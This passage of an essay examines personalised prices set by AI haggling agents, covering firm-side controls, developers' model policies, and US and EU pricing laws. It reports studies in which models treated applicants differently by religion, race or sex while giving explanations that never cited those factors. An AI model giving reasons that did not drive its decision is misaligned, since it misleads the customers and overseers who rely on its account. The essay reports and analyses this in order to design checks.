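A recorded reason is useful only if it affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about loans, jobs and university places, changing one fact about the applicant at a time. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of answers, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a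 decisive problem for one version of the applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring. They checked Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the signs of race or sex had reversed its decision, and the reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A firm that asks its agent to explain Ben's $98 price may get a plausible answer about travel time even though travel time had no effect on the price.

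The remedy is to make the agent choose a reason from a fixed list, such as "rival's written quote", before any discount is set. Software then applies the discount attached to that reason, so the logged reason is the one that produced the discount. The agent could still apply the list unevenly, for example by taking Ana's word that she has a rival's quote but asking Ben for proof. And if the list includes "other", the agent may use it for most of its discounts.

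### Checking each offer, and each complaint

Before the agent sends a quote, software can compare it with the median price in recent deals with comparable customers. If the last 20 such customers paid a median of $85 and the tolerance is $5, the software blocks a quote of $98. It can then lower the quote to $90 or pass the case to a member of staff.

The check needs enough past sales, so it is little help with a new product. It can also let prices rise gradually. Suppose all 20 of those customers paid $85, and the agent then always quotes the highest price allowed and every customer accepts. After 11 sales, the median rises to $90. The firm can prevent this by fixing the reference price until its costs change. A tolerance of $5 would also let the agent charge every woman $4 more than every man, so the check doesn't replace an audit.

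A route to a human helps customers only if they know when they have grounds to complain. Ben has no reason to complain about $98 unless the firm tells him what comparable customers typically paid. Refunding only the people who complain can also create new inequality. Suppose the agent overcharges 100 people by $13 each and two of them complain. If the firm refunds only those two, it keeps $1,274 of the $1,300. Spivack considers discounts in response to complaints common and acceptable, which is reasonable for a late delivery. But when a complaint reveals an unjustified price, the firm should find the other people who paid it and refund them too.

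For essential goods, Spivack proposes that the pricing system automatically trigger a human review when a price passes a threshold or rises too many times in a given period, which doesn't rely on customers noticing anything. An agent that sells repair contracts could do the same whenever its quotes to comparable customers differ too much. Staff would have to review some false alarms, and tired reviewers may start approving everything.

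### What the model's developer allows

A firm that builds none of these controls still gets a few from the company that trained its model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the business that deploys Claude an "operator" and the person who chats with it a "user". Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. But whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default not manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency, or facilitate illegal discrimination or breaches of consumer protection law. Claude would break these rules if it followed an instruction to invent a deadline for Ben.

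Ben may get less explicit protection if he sends a buyer's agent, because the protections that an operator can't override are for users, and that agent isn't a user. Anthropic still wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests".

None of these rules requires Claude to give comparable customers the same terms. A firm might tell it to offer smaller discounts to people who sound keen, which has an obvious business reason where it is lawful. Anthropic says that Claude shouldn't follow operators when this means withholding information from users in ways that damage their interests. Ben could use Ana's price, but he could also use the firm's lowest acceptable price, which any bargaining agent has to keep secret. The more natural reading is therefore that Claude may withhold such figures but not lie about them. If Ben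 asks whether anyone has paid less, Claude can decline to answer but shouldn't falsely say no. Operators must also accept Anthropic's usage policies, which makes them responsible for using Claude appropriately in their products.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer, meaning the firm that builds on the model, and then the user's. A shopper who talks to a shop's chatbot is a user, so the shop's instructions outrank the shopper's. OpenAI's highest rules mostly prohibit things like serious harm and breaking the law. Beyond those, OpenAI aims to give developers "broad latitude", trusting that firms with overly restrictive rules for users will be less competitive. But customers won't switch to a rival over a rule or price gap they don't know about, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of a developer's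 instructions.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026. The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover topics such as teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits, but not pricing. Models also don't follow such documents perfectly. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

### Can consistency raise prices?

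The strictest promise a firm can make is a best-price guarantee, which gives every customer the lowest price the firm charges anyone, with a refund if somebody later pays less. Economists have long argued that this promise can make a seller concede less.

Suppose the repair contract costs $60 to honour and ten people like Ben have bought it for $98. Ana would pay at most $88. Without the guarantee, selling to her at $85 earns the firm $25. With it, the firm must also refund $13 to each of the ten, so it loses $105 by making the sale. The agent therefore turns Ana away, and nobody gets a refund. The guarantee also makes the agent's refusals more believable, because customers can see what a concession would cost. A rival that knows the firm won't cut its price to win individual customers also has less reason to cut its own.

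AI agents may strengthen this effect because they can send out every refund automatically, whereas a customer with a paper guarantee might never have heard about a later discount.

The best-known evidence comes from American drug prices. From 1991, drug makers had to give Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the best price they gave private buyers. A 1997 study by the economist Fiona Scott Morton found that the prices of branded drugs with generic competitors then rose by about 4% on average, while the prices of drugs still under patent didn't rise significantly. But Medicaid was a very large buyer, so a discount for one private customer could cost a drug maker far more than it would cost a shop.

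Britain's ban on price walking in insurance is closer to Ben's case, and its effects were milder. New customers' prices rose, but the regulator's researchers didn't find that the ban had raised prices on average.

Charging everyone the same price can also lower what some people pay. Suppose the firm must charge everyone either $85 or $98, and all of its 100 customers would pay $85. At $85 it earns $25 from each customer, or $2,500 in total. At $98 it earns $38 from each person who still buys, so the higher price is more profitable only if at least 66 of them would pay it. If fewer would, the firm does better by charging $85, and people like Ben save $13. Otherwise it does better by charging $98, and people like Ana don't buy.

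A firm can avoid most of the deterrent by comparing each quote with the median price instead of the lowest. If 20 recent customers paid $90 and Ana gets the contract for $85, the median is still $90 and the firm owes no refunds. Stated conditions also help, because a discount that requires a rival's quote goes only to customers who have one. But if the firm uses the median, the agent could keep giving a few people better deals for no good reason. The firm could limit such discounts to, say, one sale in 50, which would leave room for a customer like Ana who would otherwise walk away.

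## What the law requires when terms are personal

These controls are mostly voluntary. As of December 2026, American laws on personalized pricing don't require a firm to give comparable customers the same terms. Some require the firm to tell customers that it used their personal data to set prices, and others forbid it to use the data that way at all. Discrimination law, which compares how similar people are treated, applies separately.

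### Telling customers that a price is personal

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) defines personal data as anything that identifies, or could reasonably be linked to, a specific consumer or device. A firm whose algorithm uses such data to set a consumer's price must put this notice next to the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

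Ana at $85 and Ben at $98 would see the same eleven-word notice. Ben wouldn't learn which data the firm had used, whether it had raised or lowered his price, or what anyone else paid. Enforcement is also lenient. The state's attorney general must first send a letter giving the firm time to comply, and a firm that still doesn't comply risks a penalty of at most $1,000 per violation. Retailers challenged the Act on free speech grounds, but a federal court called the notice "plainly factual" and upheld it, according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*.

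Connecticut's notice, which firms must use from 1 February 2027, is more informative: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state laws, explains that firms don't have to give this notice for online discounts or when the price is the "bona fide market price". If a court accepted the repair contract's $100 list price as the market price, Ben would probably get no notice at $98.

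The broadest disclosure duty is still a proposal, in the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). Congress hasn't given the commission the power to ban personal prices outright, so the commission relies on a general law against unfair or deceptive practices. Under the proposal, where people reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a firm should disclose that the price is personal, what the personalisation is based on, and which types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" wouldn't be enough. A firm could probably comply by telling customers that the price reflects an estimate of what they are willing to pay, drawn from their past purchases through the same account. Few shops will want to say this, and the duty may be meant largely to discourage personal pricing.

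The FTC voted 2–0 in August to invite comments for 30 days on a proposed statement about personalised prices. Its examples of prices that would raise concerns without disclosure include a hotel charging a guest more because it has worked out that they are travelling to a funeral, and a ride company charging more because the customer's phone has none of its rivals' apps. The commission takes no position on whether such prices would still be unfair after full disclosure. The statement wouldn't bind anyone, and the commission would have to prove in each case that the firm had broken an existing law.

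Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required traders to tell people, before they buy online, if automated decision-making personalised the price. As with New York's notice, traders have to disclose only that the price was personalised. The requirement doesn't apply to a price that rises for everyone when demand rises. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could go further, but it imposes no duties on firms yet.

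### Banning the use of personal data

Legislators have passed several bans since April 2026, although most of them haven't started.

| Ban | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since 1 October | Most food from large grocers and delivery services | Attorney general, after 45 days' notice |
| Connecticut | Starts on 1 February 2027 | Retail goods, including digital ones, and food delivery | Attorney general |
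| New Jersey | Starts on 1 August 2027 | Groceries, including cleaning products and pet food | Attorney general and customers |
| New York City | Council passed it on 12 November; the mayor hasn't signed it | Goods and services generally | City consumer agency |
| New York State | Legislature passed it in June; the governor hasn't signed it | Goods and services generally | Attorney general |

Only the two New York bills would clearly cover Ana and Ben's repair contract, because it is a service, not a grocery. The city's bill passed by 44 votes to 5, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed it as awaiting the mayor's decision on 4 December. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has praised the bill, so a veto seems unlikely. It would allow fines of up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the ban (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal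 data*).

The state bill, the One Fair Price Act, is tougher. A first violation could cost $5,000 and each later one $20,000, or the profit from the violation if that is larger. The bill would also replace the existing notice about personal prices, since firms could no longer charge them. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that advocates worry she could weaken the bill's wording before signing it. It also reports that Seattle's ban became law in October. The version the city council debated in August covered grocers' prices in shops and online, according to GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*.

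Bills in two other states came close to becoming law. On 2 June, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill on individual prices and wages. California's bill passed the Assembly by 42 to 21 in May and the Senate by 22 to 14 on 31 August, the last day of the session, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk* reports that the Assembly then missed the midnight deadline to approve the Senate's amendments. Supporters would have to start again with a new bill.

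Of the three states with new laws, only New Jersey lets customers sue, and they can claim three times their loss. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that nobody knows how a court would calculate that loss. Suppose Ana paid $85 for groceries and Ben paid $98 for the same ones. If the court compared Ben's price with Ana's, he lost $13 and could claim $39, but if it compared his price with a list price of $100, he lost nothing.

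Customers elsewhere depend on the attorney general or a city agency. An earlier version of New York State's bill let individuals sue, but legislators removed that provision in negotiations. New York City's consumer agency also asked the council to let customers sue.

### The legislators' lists of permitted grounds

Every ban has exceptions, which amount to a list of reasons that legislators accept for charging people different prices.

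| Ban | Loyalty schemes | Differences in cost | Groups such as veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Allowed if anyone can choose to join | Allowed, as are local differences in supply and demand | No separate exception needed, as the ban covers only higher prices |
| Connecticut | Allowed if customers enrol | Allowed if "justifiable" | Allowed on public, uniform terms |
| New Jersey | Allowed if customers opt in and the terms are uniform | Allowed if reasonable and the price changes at most once in 24 hours | Allowed on public, uniform terms |
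| New York State bill | Allowed on disclosed, uniform terms | Partly allowed, through location data that customers share | Allowed on disclosed, uniform terms |

New York City's bill also allows loyalty schemes and discounts for veterans and students. So the lists all include discounts that people can look up and claim, which fits the moral case for open discounts. This also explains why a pensioner's bus fare is legally safe everywhere, while a secret discount for someone who seems hesitant usually isn't.

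The bills differ more on cost. California's failed bill would have exempted any price difference that came solely from the cost of providing the good to different customers. New York State's bill has no such general exception, at least as summarized in Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). A firm could use a location that the customer knowingly shares to work out the cost of a journey for transport or delivery, or to assess local supply and demand. That might cover Ben's two-hour distance from a technician, but it wouldn't cover the age of his fridge, which is also data about him. The firm would have to argue that a contract for an old fridge is a different service from a contract for a new one. That argument is sensible, but it would be odd if cost, the least controversial reason for a higher price, depended on it.

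Some exceptions are broad enough to allow the practices that the bans are meant to stop. Connecticut lets a shop offer a special price to keep a customer, attract a new one or win back one who left, if it prominently posts the discount and its terms. Loyal customers who never threaten to leave can still pay more. In Maryland, a grocer may offer a price to anyone who consents to share personal data in return, so the ban might not cover a deal that a shopper gets by clicking "agree".

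Maryland has a second rule, stricter than its ban on higher prices. Large grocers and delivery services may not use data about a protected characteristic in a way that denies a customer an advantage others get. A personal discount that went only to customers of one religion could break this rule even if nobody paid more than the list price.

### Credit, insurance and pay

The New York disclosure Act exempts insurers and many financial firms, and the state's new bill exempts insurers and some credit decisions. The FTC gives the usual reason, which is that the price of a loan or an insurance policy has to reflect the individual customer's risk. But the disclosure Act exempts the insurer as a whole, not just the part of a premium that reflects risk. If a New York insurer charged Ben more because he rarely compares prices, it wouldn't have to give him the notice.

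Lenders and insurers have their own disclosure rules. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that charges someone more because of a credit report must tell them so, and they can get a free copy of the report to check for errors. Many states have similar rules for insurers. Such a notice is more useful to a customer than New York's eleven-word disclosure because it leads to a report the customer can correct. But borrowers still can't learn from it whether an agent conceded more to someone else.

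The EU's AI Act will require firms to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, or make decisions about the terms of people's work, but not an agent that haggles over repair contracts. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

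None of the bans in the tables covers pay, so these pricing laws give nurses who bid against each other for shifts less protection than a New Jersey shopper buying pet food. Colorado's vetoed bill would have forbidden employers to set individual wages by feeding surveillance data about a worker into an algorithm. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws on automated decisions and surveillance at work. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules that make work platforms explain automated decisions affecting people's earnings.

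### Is a haggled price a personal price?

Legislators wrote these laws mainly for posted prices, and the laws fit haggling agents badly. Suppose an agent knows only that Ana has just typed "I'll give you $80", and it counters with $85. Under a literal reading of the New York disclosure Act, her offer is personal data because it could be linked to her device, so the $85 is a price set by an algorithm using personal data. The same is true of nearly every other counter-offer a bot makes.

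A court might read the Act more narrowly. A bid is part of the bargain itself, and Ana made hers to change the price, whereas she probably didn't browse for that reason. But the definition has no exception for what a customer says while haggling. A cautious firm would show the notice with every offer. This would cost little, but customers would soon stop reading it.

Ben's case is clearer if the agent raised his price because he told it that he keeps insulin in the fridge, since it would then have used information about his health against him. The FTC gives a similar example, in which a ride company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggest that the passenger's life is in danger. A firm can't excuse the higher price by saying that Ben volunteered the information, because he didn't offer it as a reason to charge him more.

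New Jersey's definition covers personal data "derived, or inferred from other data", which includes what the agent works out for itself. If a grocer's agent guessed from a shopper's questions that they would pay $110, the guess would count even though nobody had typed it or stored it in a field. This partly answers Alavi and Nozari's point that rules aimed at data fields miss what an agent learns by talking. To prove that the guess had changed the price, however, an enforcer would need the transcript and probably a replay as well.

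If a haggled price counts as personal, a ban's exceptions for discounts are unlikely to cover it. Under New York State's bill, a discount must be available to everyone who meets clearly disclosed conditions, and arguing well for a lower price isn't a disclosed condition. A published offer of $10 off for anyone with a rival's written quote is more likely to qualify, as long as the agent applies it evenly. The bans would therefore push firms towards stated conditions. This issue will arise sooner in Connecticut, because its ban covers goods such as furniture. A shop there could describe its haggling bot as a way to attract new customers, but it would have to post the discounted price and the terms, which would make the bot's lowest price public and leave little to haggle over.

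The bans don't cover prices set at random. An agent that draws a new random number for each customer can quote Ana $85 and Ben $98 without using any personal data, so a price test like Instacart's would mostly remain legal if it was random, as the company said. If the firm instead calculates each price from a scrambled account number, so that customers can't get a better price by asking again, it is using data linked to a specific person. Read literally, the New York bills would forbid this second method and allow the first, even though the second gives each customer a more stable price.

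The FTC's approach depends on what customers expect, and the commission accepts that personal prices are normal in some markets. Shoppers who see a "negotiate price" button can tell that others may pay less, but not that the bot has looked at their purchase history. The commission also objects to misleading people about the basis of a price. The button is therefore no defence if the agent tells Ben that his $98 price is a reward for loyalty when it is based on a guess about his income.

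### Discounts from an inflated list price

Under Maryland's ban, a grocer could still inflate its list price and call every personal price a discount. New Jersey and Connecticut avoid this problem by banning price differences in either direction unless an exception applies. New York State's bill would forbid firms from using surveillance pricing to adjust the reference price.

Older law also helps here. The FTC's proposal cites a 1965 Supreme Court decision holding that it is deceptive to claim falsely that a product ordinarily sells for an inflated price, even if the buyer gets full value for the money. If most customers pay $85 and the firm's agent tells Ben that people usually pay $100, the claim is false and the firm may be liable in any state. If the agent only calls $100 the list price, and some customers do pay it, Ben's case is much weaker. A firm could choose its words carefully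 enough to stay within the law and still leave Ben with the same wrong impression.

### Who answers for the agent's offer

A firm is generally responsible for the offers its AI agent makes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered an airline chatbot that had told a grieving customer he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it rests on the ordinary reasoning that a firm can't easily disown offers made by an agent it uses to deal with customers.

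Most American states have also adopted a model law under which software can make a contract with a person even if no employee looks at it. If Ben accepts $98, the firm has a deal, and it probably has one even if the agent foolishly agrees to $80. A firm can usually withdraw an offer before the customer accepts it, but afterwards it needs a defence, such as an obvious mistake. A court might let the firm out of a $1 contract, because a customer who talked the agent into that price should have known that something had gone wrong, but $80 is not low enough to be an obvious mistake.

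More than one company may be liable for a personal price. Both New York bills cover "service providers" as well as the firm that sells to the customer, so the vendor of a haggling bot could face penalties if its software used forbidden data. Liability is less clear if the firm told the agent to ignore customers' health and it still quoted Ben more because of the insulin. The state bill defines the offence by what the pricing algorithm does with personal data, so the instruction might reduce the penalty but probably wouldn't be a defence. The firm will want logs showing that it tested the instruction.

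### Do the bans take away discounts?

Business groups have objected to nearly every one of these bills on the ground that they would ban personalized discounts. The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026) accepts that firms shouldn't use personal data to charge anyone more than the standard price, but objects that the One Fair Price Act also forbids them to charge less. In its examples, a grocer would have to give "just for you" coupons, which the paper estimates save $20 to $50 a week, to every member of a loyalty scheme. A newspaper couldn't offer a lapsed subscriber a rate of 99 cents a month for three months, and a clothes shop couldn't take 10% off a coat because a customer had left it in an online basket.

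Governor Polis gave a similar reason for his veto. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reports that he thought the bill too broad and feared it could discourage discounts. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) adds that firms facing different city and state rules would probably drop all discounts based on data rather than risk two fines for the same discount.

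Part of this case is out of date because the Business Council was attacking an earlier draft of the New York bill. It warned that shops couldn't automatically apply a pensioner's discount and that "subscribe and save" deals might disappear. According to Loeb & Loeb and Wilson Sonsini, the version that passed lets shops apply permitted discounts automatically if they notify the customer, and it exempts subscribe-and-save deals. *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that testified for the Colorado bill, likewise replies that the bill exempted a long list of discounts.

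Supporters also question whether secret discounts benefit shoppers much. In KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026), they say that shops could still offer discounts if they explained who qualifies. A parent might shop elsewhere after learning that a shop had taken 5% off nappies because it knew the parent needed them. A union official quoted by the Seattle Mayor's Office accused grocers of using personal data to create "fake discounts".

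The industry is right that a ban would end some real discounts. The lapsed subscriber who pays 99 cents gains from the offer, and a public version would cost the newspaper much more because every subscriber would ask for it. But other customers fund these discounts, at least in part, by paying higher prices. Suppose a grocer gives a fifth of its customers personal coupons worth $20 a week. If a ban made it spread the same money over everyone, each customer would get $4 a week. Those who had coupons would each lose $16 a week, and the others would each gain $4.

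The grocer might also keep the money. How much would reach customers depends mainly on competition, and the ZipRecruiter experiments are a poor guide to grocery prices. Maryland is the obvious place to measure the effect of a ban, but its ban had been in force for only two months by early December and still allows personal discounts.
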